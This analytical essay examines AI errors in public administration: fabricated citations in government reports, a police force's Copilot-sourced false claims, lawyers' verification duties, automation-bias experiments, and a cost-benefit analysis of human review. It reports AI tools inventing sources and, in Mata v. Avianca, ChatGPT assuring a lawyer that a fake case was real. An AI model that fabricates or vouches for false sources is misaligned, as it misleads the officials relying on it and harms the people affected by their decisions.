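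Looking up seven articles would have taken about a quarter of an hour. It would have been more useful to ask whether any study showed that teaching body literacy reduces teenage pregnancy. By law, three quarters of the grant money must go to copying programs "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the department admitted in its notice that there was a "near absence" of education standards on body literacy. Crosscheck points out that the invented sources appeared where the law required evidence the department did not have. An official who had looked for real sources to replace them would probably have discovered that this evidence was missing.

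In August Cooper temporarily blocked the policy as "likely arbitrary and capricious". The citations took up one paragraph of his 61-page opinion. He also objected to vague terms, weak evidence for teaching abstinence alone, and the department's failure to acknowledge how much it was changing. The department would probably have lost even if all seven footnotes had been accurate. Cooper did not restore the grants it had already terminated, because a different court may have to hear those claims. According to Georgetown Law's record of the case, the recipients returned in September to ask for an order holding the funds. The case has not yet depended on which official wrote or approved the notices.

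In May 2025 the *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health, an effort led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also cited studies that did not exist. At least 21 of its 522 footnotes linked to dead pages, according to HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026). Deseret News (2025) reported that a spokesperson blamed "minor citation and formatting errors" and said the substance was unchanged. After that episode, no senior official in the department could reasonably have called an invented source unforeseeable. That would matter a great deal in a negligence claim, although Cooper did not rely on it.

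### A match that never took place

In October 2025 West Midlands Police recommended keeping fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham. A safety advisory group accepted the recommendation, and the city council acted on the group's advice, according to the Home Secretary's statement in Westminster Brief's *West Midlands Police*. In a report to the group, the police wrote that Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against West Ham in November 2023, but the clubs had played no such match. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, the chief inspector of constabulary, Cooke (2026), writes that an interviewee said the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

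The invented match did not cause the original decision. On 16 October, the group advised against admitting the fans, and the police wrote this report later, for an additional meeting on 24 October. But the chair had asked for the report so that the group could consider the question afresh, and the ban stayed in place.

Copilot may have had more influence through other claims. The police came to favour a ban because of their view of disorder in Amsterdam in 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) refers to confidential evidence that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers then repeated these claims to the advisory group and to MPs.

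A fixture list would have quickly exposed the West Ham error. Catching the more serious errors required reading official Dutch reports that the force already held. The police wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas the Dutch reports describe one Maccabi fan being thrown into a canal. The police also wrote that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but Dutch commanders gave the inspectors a figure of 1,200. Cooke attributes these errors to confirmation bias rather than to Copilot, because officers favoured information that fitted what they already believed. People with this bias are poor at checking claims that help their case, whether the claims come from a colleague or a machine. The force had a specialist intelligence team that could have reviewed the report independently, but some of the material never went through that team.

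The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the force had not used AI and that the error came from a Google search. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports that he later apologised and admitted the error came from Copilot. The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026) reports that the Home Secretary then declared she had no confidence in him, and that no Home Secretary had said this of a police chief for two decades. He stepped down that month with £57,800, according to Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure*. In August the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It has not yet published findings. The match took place on 6 November without the away fans, so no later correction could help them.

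### Deloitte's report and South Africa's draft policy

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers for missing their obligations. The department had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written. It also quoted a nonexistent passage from *Amato*, the court case that ended Robodebt's averaging.

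The department had relied on Deloitte, which had used a tool based on the AI model GPT-4o without disclosing this in the first version. The department was entitled to trust Deloitte on technical matters that it could not judge itself. But anyone can see a false quotation by looking, as with the icy school step in *Woodward*. A government lawyer who checked the quotation against *Amato* would have found the problem in minutes.

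Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed. They may well be sound, because the review also examined the system directly. But Rudge noticed that Deloitte had sometimes replaced one invented source with several real ones, which suggests that the original claim was not based on any source. The American health report raises the same doubt. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.’s MAHA report*, found that the corrected version replaced the fake citations with sources that backed its findings, and reworded some of the findings. A writer who looks for support only after making a claim will usually find some, and has little reason to look for studies that disagree.

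*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five countries or governments, including South Africa. In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy because its reference list contained fictitious sources. He thought somebody had probably included AI-generated citations without verifying them. The cabinet had relied on his department when it approved the draft for public comment, and apparently nobody in the department had opened every source on the list. The error delayed the policy, but because it was still a draft, nobody had yet lost money or rights.

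### The lawyer's duty to verify

Lawyers have the clearest rule on checking sources. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), England's High Court considered two cases together. In one, the barrister for a homeless man suing a London council cited five rulings that did not exist. When the council's lawyers asked about them, the man's side dismissed the errors as "cosmetic". In the other, a man suing a bank for £89 million did legal research with AI tools. His solicitor relied on it, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

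The court held that a lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's research, just as it would if a trainee had done the work. The court also told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to ensure their lawyers comply.

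Both lawyers had broken the rule, but only the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings. The court concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it. It chose not to start proceedings and referred her to her regulator. The solicitor was not in contempt because he had not known that the cases were fake. He still faced his regulator, because the duty to check applies even when a lawyer does not suspect an error.

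The US Justice Department's ethics office made a similar distinction in findings from November 2026. It published anonymous summaries of misconduct by two government lawyers, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026). One lawyer filed an AI-assisted document containing invented quotations and then misled the court. The office found that this lawyer broke the rules "knowingly and intentionally".

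The summary matches the case of Rudy Renfer, who defended the government in civil lawsuits in North Carolina. According to Klemchuk's *More Than a Fine*, Renfer said he had accidentally saved another file over his brief, panicked and used AI to write it again. He believed he had edited it adequately. He lost his job, and a judge reprimanded him for the filing and his lack of candour afterwards. The AI Incident Database records that senior leaders of his office also had to appear in court. This is a useful feature of the lawyers' rule, because supervisors who must explain an error in public have a reason to ask beforehand whether the work has been checked.

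The second lawyer had uploaded protected documents to a public AI program, which the office called reckless. The breach happened at upload, so verifying the program's answer would not have undone it.

The rule suits court papers unusually well because most published judgments are in searchable databases and an opponent has a strong incentive to look for false citations. A minister's briefing may draw on unpublished figures and reports, and nobody is paid to challenge it. Talmor and Rudge were both outsiders reading public documents. If the same invented sources had appeared in a confidential briefing, they might never have been discovered. Internal checking is therefore more important for officials than for lawyers, even though lawyers have a stricter duty.

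### When an official trusts the tool

Some lawyers have argued that they thought the tool was reliable. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer said that he had mistaken ChatGPT for a search engine. When he asked it whether one of the cases it had given him was real, it replied that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them. In the South African case *Northbound Processing* (2025), the judge referred the lawyers to their regulator even though they had used a tool advertised as trained only on South African judgments and legislation. A model trained on real judgments can still invent one, because it generates text that resembles its training data.

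An official who honestly believes that a tool checks its citations is not lying, and is usually not reckless. The belief excuses carelessness only if the official had good grounds for it, and a supplier's advertisement is a poor ground. In 2024 Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had promoted as avoiding or greatly reducing invented answers. The tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time.

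An official has a better excuse for not checking sources if the tool displays the relevant passage from each one and the agency has tested it on documents like its own. The official can then reasonably trust the tool on whether a source exists, at least for routine work. An official also has a fairly good excuse if their employer supplied the tool, described it as verified and gave staff no library access, and most of the blame should then move to the employer. But the excuse is much weaker for the one or two sources a decision depends on. Opening them takes a few minutes, and the official has to understand them anyway to make the decision.

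### How often citations are wrong

The error rate of AI models depends on the subject, on whether the model searches for sources or writes them from memory, and on what counts as an error. The best-known measurements come from models much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so they are a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often errors occur now.

In 2023 Walters and Wilder found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fabricated, compared with 18% for the newer GPT-4. In 2025 Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for reviews of mental health research, and it fabricated 35 of 176 citations, or about 20%. The rate was 6% for depression but almost 30% for two less-studied disorders. The body literacy case fits this pattern, since a model trained on little research about a subject has few real sources to cite.

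Web search largely solves the problem of nonexistent sources, because the model can link to pages it has found. It does less to ensure that those pages support the claims. Wu and colleagues (2025) checked medical answers against their cited sources and found that the sources did not support about 30% of the individual statements from GPT-4o with web search. People make this mistake too. In a 2015 review of medical journals, Jergas and Baethge found errors in about a quarter of the statements that authors attributed to other papers, and roughly half of those errors were serious. A careful official should therefore also open important sources in a human adviser's briefing.

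These figures are a problem for any rule aimed only at fake citations. Suppose an older model writes 100 citations, of which 20 are invented and another 20 are real but do not support the claims they are cited for. Checking that each source exists finds half of the 40 errors. Suppose a newer model that searches the web also writes 100 citations and invents none, but 15 do not support their claims. The same check finds none of these errors, and the official can truthfully certify that every source is real.

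An invented source has also been a useful warning, because it shows that nobody opened the source and so casts doubt on the rest of the document. The invented West Ham match drew attention to a police report whose worse errors concerned real events in Amsterdam. As tools stop inventing sources, readers will lose that warning while some of the other errors remain. In *Ayinde*, the barrister had also written that the council must house a homeless person while it reviews a refusal, when the Housing Act only permits it to. The Act is real and the section number was correct, so only someone who read the section would have noticed the error.

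## What human reviewers catch

Legal rules about verification, such as the lawyers' duty in *Ayinde*, mostly rest on the assumption that people who look will notice an error. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1990s. They have found that some reviewers never look at the evidence, while others look at it and still accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. People who rely on a system for long enough may also lose the skill they need to judge it.

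### Not looking

Much of the early research was about aviation. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues asked 80 students to monitor the gauges of a simulated aircraft. Half also had a computer that told them when a gauge needed attention. When the computer failed to mention a problem, the students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who had only the gauges. Both groups could see the same gauges, but the students with the computer had largely stopped watching them.

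An official who opens only the files that a system flags, and so misses a case it did not flag, makes what researchers call an omission error. Following a system's wrong advice despite contrary evidence is a commission error. Most of the people harmed in Robodebt, in Michigan and by face matches were victims of commission errors.

Officials also skim what they read. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, run between May and July 2025, that gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 questions about food stamps, the American benefit that helps poor households buy food. Almost 37% of the caseworkers failed a test of whether they were reading the instructions closely. The researchers kept these caseworkers in the main results, reasoning that caseworkers' attention is often divided at work too.

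Some caseworkers answered questions unaided, and others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. They typically took 38 seconds per question without a suggestion and 37 seconds with one. Since the second group also had to read the suggestion, they probably spent less time thinking about the question itself.

### Accepting a wrong output

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine, where wrong computer advice can mislead even doctors who look at the evidence. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed 74 studies, with a focus on healthcare. Pooling the comparable results showed that wrong computer advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a doctor who would be wrong in 20% of cases without advice would be wrong in about 25% after bad advice. Most of the research still found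 that people did better overall with the computer than without it.

Later experiments with AI found larger effects. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, even though they had the mammograms in front of them.

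The caseworker experiment is closer to an official's daily work and used text from a language model. The researchers chose in advance which of the chatbot's suggestions would be wrong, so that each caseworker saw a chatbot that was between 53% and 100% accurate. The table gives the share of correct answers on 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
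|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

The result for easy questions matters most for the law. Three quarters of caseworkers knew the answer on their own, but fewer than a third gave it after seeing a wrong suggestion. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Across all 35 questions, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion did slightly worse than random guessing among four or five options.

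The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and they agreed with inaccurate chatbots about as often as with accurate ones. Years of experience made little difference.

But the researchers had asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, so the experiment measured only whether they could spot errors using what they already knew. A caseworker who checked the policy manual might have caught many of the wrong suggestions.

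Training in AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians made wrong diagnoses after following a leading language model's advice. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

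There is less evidence about judges. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani judges into groups with and without an AI assistant built for their courts. Judges trained on the assistant itself were more likely to adopt it than those with general training. A court system that trains judges on a specific assistant should expect them to rely on it more, so it also needs to know how often they catch its mistakes.

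### Checking faces

In *Herring*, comparing the computer record with a paper copy exposed the error. Comparing two faces is much less reliable, even for people who do it for a living.

Australia's passport office uses software that compares each applicant's photograph with more than a million others and returns the closest matches. An officer then checks whether the applicant already has a passport under another name. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on this task in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidate photographs, and had to pick out the applicant or say that nobody matched. Half of the sets of eight included an older photograph of the applicant.

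Passport officers, who checked an average of 60 such lists a day at work, were right 48% of the time, the same as a comparison group made up mostly of students. Someone who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50% but never caught a fraud. The officers' length of service made no difference. Seven specialist examiners were right 69% of the time. They missed about as many true matches as the others but less often chose the wrong person, which is the error that leads to false arrests in police work.

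The task was hard because the photographs were taken up to ten years apart and the software had selected the other candidates for looking like the applicant, as it does when a line-up follows a face search. But officers also make mistakes without the software's lookalikes. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports an earlier test in which officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

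### When errors are rare

Half of the lists in the 2015 test contained a match, but matches are rare in practice. White and colleagues cite an estimate that about one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. That rarity probably makes detection worse, because people are more likely to miss things they seldom see.

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this rare-target effect in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Searchers gave up sooner after finding nothing in dozens of images, though the tools were no harder to see.

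Megan Papesh and Stephen Goldinger found a similar effect for faces in 2014. Participants had to say whether two photographs showed the same person, and they missed far more mismatches when 10% of the pairs were mismatched than when 50% were. The effect persisted when the researchers let participants correct their answers, asked how certain they were, and offered them a second look. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites research in which people also became worse at spotting mismatches over a long session and under time pressure.

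The effect might be smaller for a caseworker comparing two figures in a benefit file than for someone scanning images of luggage or faces. But if it applies to caseworkers at all, reviewers in most experiments on AI advice catch a larger share of errors than they would in an office. Almost a third of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong, as were nearly half of those from the worst chatbot. A caseworker whose system is right 99 times in 100 has much less reason to expect an error in the next file.

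### Rejecting a right output

Reviewers also do harm by overriding a system that is right. When the chatbot in the caseworker experiment was 80% to 93% accurate, caseworkers scored 73%, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. Even with a perfect chatbot, they got only 65% of hard questions right. Their accuracy levelled off as the chatbot continued to improve, which Gosciak and colleagues call the "AI underreliance plateau" and attribute to a lack of trust. The same caseworkers trusted wrong suggestions too much, which makes sense if they could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

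American judges often depart from risk scores. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) collects evidence from several places where judges regularly detained people the algorithm had recommended for release. Judges were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score. Overall, such tools have changed judges' pretrial and sentencing decisions only modestly or not at all.

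People may also follow or reject advice depending on whom it concerns. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers with the help of a performance prediction for each teacher that other evidence contradicted. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had.

None of the three experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, found evidence of automation bias, which here means following the algorithm more than the human expert. Participants may still have followed both too readily, so the result is consistent with the finding that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists and caseworkers. It suggests that officials would have a similar problem with a confident human adviser.

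Participants in the second experiment also showed selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no comparable result from before the scandal, so it is reasonable to suspect selective adherence among officials, though it has not been established.

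Other research also suggests that professionals prefer advice they already agree with. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers followed a mock predictive policing system when it confirmed their intuition. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had about 1,400 Italian and German professionals make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI system or a biased one. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. The fair system reduced discrimination by gender but not by nationality. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab, which published an account of the experiment (2025), concluded that human oversight alone does not prevent discrimination.

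### Losing the skill

Reviewers may become less able to catch errors they would once have caught. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool to help doctors find polyps, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the tool, some before the clinics adopted it and some after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

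The 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the second period began only months after the first. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics were busier in the second period. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer growths. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but it does not prove that using AI reduced the doctors' skill.

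No comparable measurement seems to exist for officials. The risk is probably greatest for someone who has never done the work without the system. A compliance officer who worked before Robodebt had phoned employers and seen how irregular casual earnings are, but a recruit who had only approved averaged figures might never have learned why the average could be wrong.

### What improves review, and what doesn't

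The most popular remedy is to have the system explain its recommendations, but this has worked poorly. Explanations did not change the Dutch officers' trust in the system. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations over several rounds, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. One reason may be that an ordinary explanation gives reasons only for the system's own answer, even when that answer is wrong.

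Giving people the case for more than one answer works better. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), some participants saw a language model's guess along with arguments for both possible answers, and others saw only the guess. When the guess was wrong, those who had read both sides were more accurate, although the researchers had not planned this analysis. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested a related idea on people choosing which legal provision to cite when reporting illegal online content. Some had help from "evaluative" AI, which offers evidence for and against several options instead of defending one. When the AI was wrong, they chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people given a conventional explanation. This is the largest improvement from changing how AI presents its advice in the experiments described here.

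An agency can also make officials give their own answer before they see the AI's output. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system. Wrong support harmed people's judgments more when they saw it before forming their own view. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that designs that made people think first reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but participants liked these designs least. Forming a view first also takes time, so an agency that bought a system to save time may be reluctant to require it.

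According to *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, people in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A caseworker whose manager counts only the number of demands signed each month has an incentive to sign quickly instead. The paper also reports that two people working together did no better than one, so an agency should be careful about treating a second signature as a second check. In Detroit, two colleagues confirmed the mistaken match with Porcha Woodruff.

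The evidence on warnings is mixed. In one of the flight simulations, people who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system did better than those who weren't. Green points to other research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify. Gosciak and colleagues caution that warnings could make people distrust correct suggestions. Confidence scores help little if the same cases are difficult for both the person and the model.

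More time mainly helps people who are short of it. Students in White and colleagues' first experiment in 2015 had no time limit for each list, but they finished 300 lists in about 50 minutes, or ten seconds each, and made mistakes on more than half. Most of them probably did not know about their mistakes. Feedback addresses that, and White and colleagues suggest inserting known matches into officers' ordinary work to find out how many the officers catch. They also recommend choosing reviewers by testing them. Individual scores in their test of passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so assigning the best people to the task could achieve more than giving everyone more experience.

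### Green's case against human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues, based on findings like those above, that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automation, a restriction that an agency can avoid by having a person sign off. Others require that officials be free to depart from the output, or that their oversight be "meaningful", without defining the word.

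He also argues that the policies cause harm by making bad systems acceptable. A government that would hesitate to let an unreliable algorithm decide who goes to prison feels safer if a judge has the last word. But the algorithm is just as dangerous if the judge can't correct its errors. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who signed the decision, rather than on the managers who chose the system or the company that sold it.

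Green's main example is the 2016 Wisconsin ruling that allowed judges to use a secret risk score in sentencing. The court required that judges receive a list of concerns about the tool, and upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green answers that a score has no purpose if judges may use it only to support decisions they would have made anyway. If it changes sentences, its flaws matter, and judges cannot identify the wrong scores from a list of concerns.

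There is some evidence that a human reviewer makes people more comfortable with algorithms. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration. People generally see decisions by machines as less fair than those by human judges, but they found that this gap could disappear when a human considered the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Participants were rating the procedure, so a judge who never caught an error could have earned the same approval. Green worries about this, although procedures that people consider fair also have some value of their own.

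The best evidence against Green's first claim comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports to investigate, with help from a score that predicts risk to the child. A technical fault produced wrong scores for some calls. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. Unlike most experiments, the study looked at experienced staff doing real work, with errors that no researcher had planted.

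Green acknowledges the Allegheny result but treats it as an exception, though it may show when review works. The staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, neither of which depended on the faulty score. Caseworkers answering from memory had no comparable information. The radiologists had the mammograms, but reading a mammogram takes judgment, so a suggestion can change what a doctor thinks the image shows more easily than it can change what someone reads on a payslip.

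Michigan's experience fits this explanation because staff who only repeated the computer's questions had no independent evidence of fraud. Green is right that adding a person guarantees very little and that an agency should justify a system before relying on it. But his general claim that people cannot supervise algorithms is too strong when they have independent facts and the authority to act on them.

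### What a careful person would notice

Whether a reasonable official would have noticed an error is partly a factual question, and the experiments help answer it. Suppose a caseworker reads a chatbot's wrong advice on a difficult eligibility rule, thinks about it and agrees. Most trained caseworkers would have done the same, so a court would find it hard to call that person careless for missing the mistake. Carelessness would be easier to establish if the office expected staff to open the rule before advising anyone and the caseworker didn't. People can reliably open a document they have access to, and a court can usually find out whether they did.

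The same evidence makes the agency's position worse, because researchers have published findings on automation bias for more than 25 years. An agency whose only safeguard is a person approving each output can foresee that this person will miss many errors, and probably a larger share as errors become rarer. It could measure that share by planting known errors in the work, as White and colleagues suggest for passport checks. If it has never tested its reviewers, its statement that "a human reviews every decision" doesn't show how many errors they catch.

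Low catch rates, such as the 46% for very experienced radiologists, also make it harder for a claimant to prove that a review would have prevented the harm. A claimant may therefore do better to argue that the agency failed to make a specific check, such as comparing the payslips with the demand, because that would almost certainly have exposed the error.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and the organisations that use their systems. A provider can add an on-screen warning, but the organisation decides how many files a caseworker must finish in a day and whether the payslips are easy to consult.

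## How much checking is worth its cost as errors become rare

Australia's Department of Social Services has promised that a human will check every AI output. This may not be the safest policy, because reviewers miss many errors and an agency could spend the money for their time on other safeguards. Negligence law has a well-known test, from a case about a sunken barge, for weighing a precaution's benefits against its cost.

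### The Hand formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay in New York Harbor with a cargo of flour, in a row of six barges tied to a pier. Two men from a tug adjusted the lines, and the row soon broke loose. The *Anna C* drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, its attendant, had gone ashore 21 hours before the row broke loose.

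In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) held that a barge's owner had to bear part of the loss from its sinking because the bargee was absent. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if B is less than P × L. For example, if a barge has a 1% chance of breaking loose on a given day and would then do $50,000 of damage, the owner should take a precaution that prevents this for less than $500 a day.

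Hand put no figures on the variables. He thought there could be no general rule about when a bargee must be aboard, since the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbor. He wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and required only that someone be aboard during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbor. He left open what the owner had to do at night. An agency that makes a million similar decisions a year can measure all three variables, so the formula arguably suits it better than it suited a barge owner.

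The bargee's job also resembled a reviewer's. Hand accepted that the bargee could not have kept the barges tied up, because the tug's men would have ignored him. He could only have noticed the hole and called for help. A bargee who was aboard but asleep would have been no use, so the value of having one depends on how likely he is to notice a problem.

### Applying the formula to review

Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices, and L the harm when an official acts on a wrong output. Checking one output then prevents p × d × L of harm on average.

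Each check also costs c in staff time. Reviewers sometimes override outputs that were right, which might leave a genuine debt unpaid or a genuine claimant without money. If they do this to a share f of the right outputs, and each wrong override does harm M, the average harm is (1 − p) × f × M, because 1 − p is the share of outputs that are right. Checking every output is therefore worthwhile when

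p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

In the three invented cases below, a check costs $20, and reviewers wrongly override 1% of right outputs, at a harm of $5,000 each.

| Case | Error rate (p) | Detection rate (d) | Harm of a missed error (L) | Benefit per check | Cost per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent errors | 5% | 60% | $5,000 | $150 | $67.50 |
| Rare errors | 0.2% | 30% | $5,000 | $3 | $69.90 |
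| Rare errors, high stakes | 0.2% | 30% | $200,000 | $120 | $69.90 |

An office with frequent errors should check everything. When the error rate falls from 5% to 0.2%, errors become 25 times rarer, but the benefit of a check falls by a factor of 50, because reviewers who rarely see errors probably also catch a smaller share of them, as the experiments on luggage and faces suggest.

When errors are rare, review would do harm even if it were free, because $49.90 of the $69.90 comes from wrong overrides. Over a million decisions, reviewers would correct 600 of the 2,000 wrong outputs and wrongly override 9,980 correct ones. An office with errors this rare should ask reviewers to point to a document, rather than get a manager's approval, before they override an output.

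Review becomes worthwhile again once a missed error does more than about $116,500 of harm, as a wrongful arrest might. But wrong overrides are often more harmful in such cases too. If dismissing a correct warning about a child in danger also does $200,000 of harm, the cost per check rises to $2,016 and review does far more damage than it prevents. High stakes alone therefore don't justify a human check, because its value also depends on which kind of mistake is worse and how often reviewers make it.

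### The people the formula leaves out

It may be reasonable for an office not to read every output when errors are rare, but an error rate of 0.2% across a million decisions still harms 2,000 people. If each loses $5,000, their losses total $10 million. Reading every output would cost $20 million in staff time, so the office could compensate all 2,000 people for half that amount. Negligence law would not require it to compensate them, because an office that takes every worthwhile precaution is not careless.

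The formula counts harm to everyone, but an agency's budget mainly records its own costs. Reviewers' wages are an expense, while money that someone pays towards a false debt looks like income. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar problem in companies. Automation gets cheaper as computing power grows, but verification still takes human time, so it becomes "privately rational" for a company to use unverified systems even if society is worse off. Their model is theoretical, but it fits Michigan's unemployment agency, which collected penalties on its computer's false findings of fraud.

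The agency may also be wrong to think errors are rare. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested AI models on real office tasks from the research group Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best models earned 65% of the available marks on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Copying a date from a form is much easier than planning a research project, so an agency needs error rates for its own tasks.

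An average error rate can also hide a lot of variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Models that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and many did worse when the instructions were reworded but meant the same thing. If a benefits office used such a model, two people with identical claims could get different answers because their caseworkers phrased the question differently.

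### Random audits

An agency can estimate its error rate by checking a random sample of outputs. If one output in 1,000 were wrong, the chance that 3,000 randomly chosen outputs would all be right is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who checks 3,000 and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. At $20 per check, the sample costs $60,000, while checking every output would cost $20 million. If the true rate were 0.2%, the audit would typically find about six errors, and the agency could look for their causes.

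This calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they catch 30%, a clean audit shows only that the error rate is below about 0.33%. Auditors should therefore make the checks that ordinary reviewers have no time for, such as obtaining payslips and phoning employers. Even at $200 a case, the audit would cost $600,000, or 3% of the price of reading everything.

A random sample can easily miss a problem that affects few people. Suppose 1,000 of the million claimants have an unusual work history and the system gets half their cases wrong. The sample would include only about three of them, and there is a 22% chance that the auditors would see none of the 500 errors. An agency that suspects trouble in a particular group should sample extra cases from that group.

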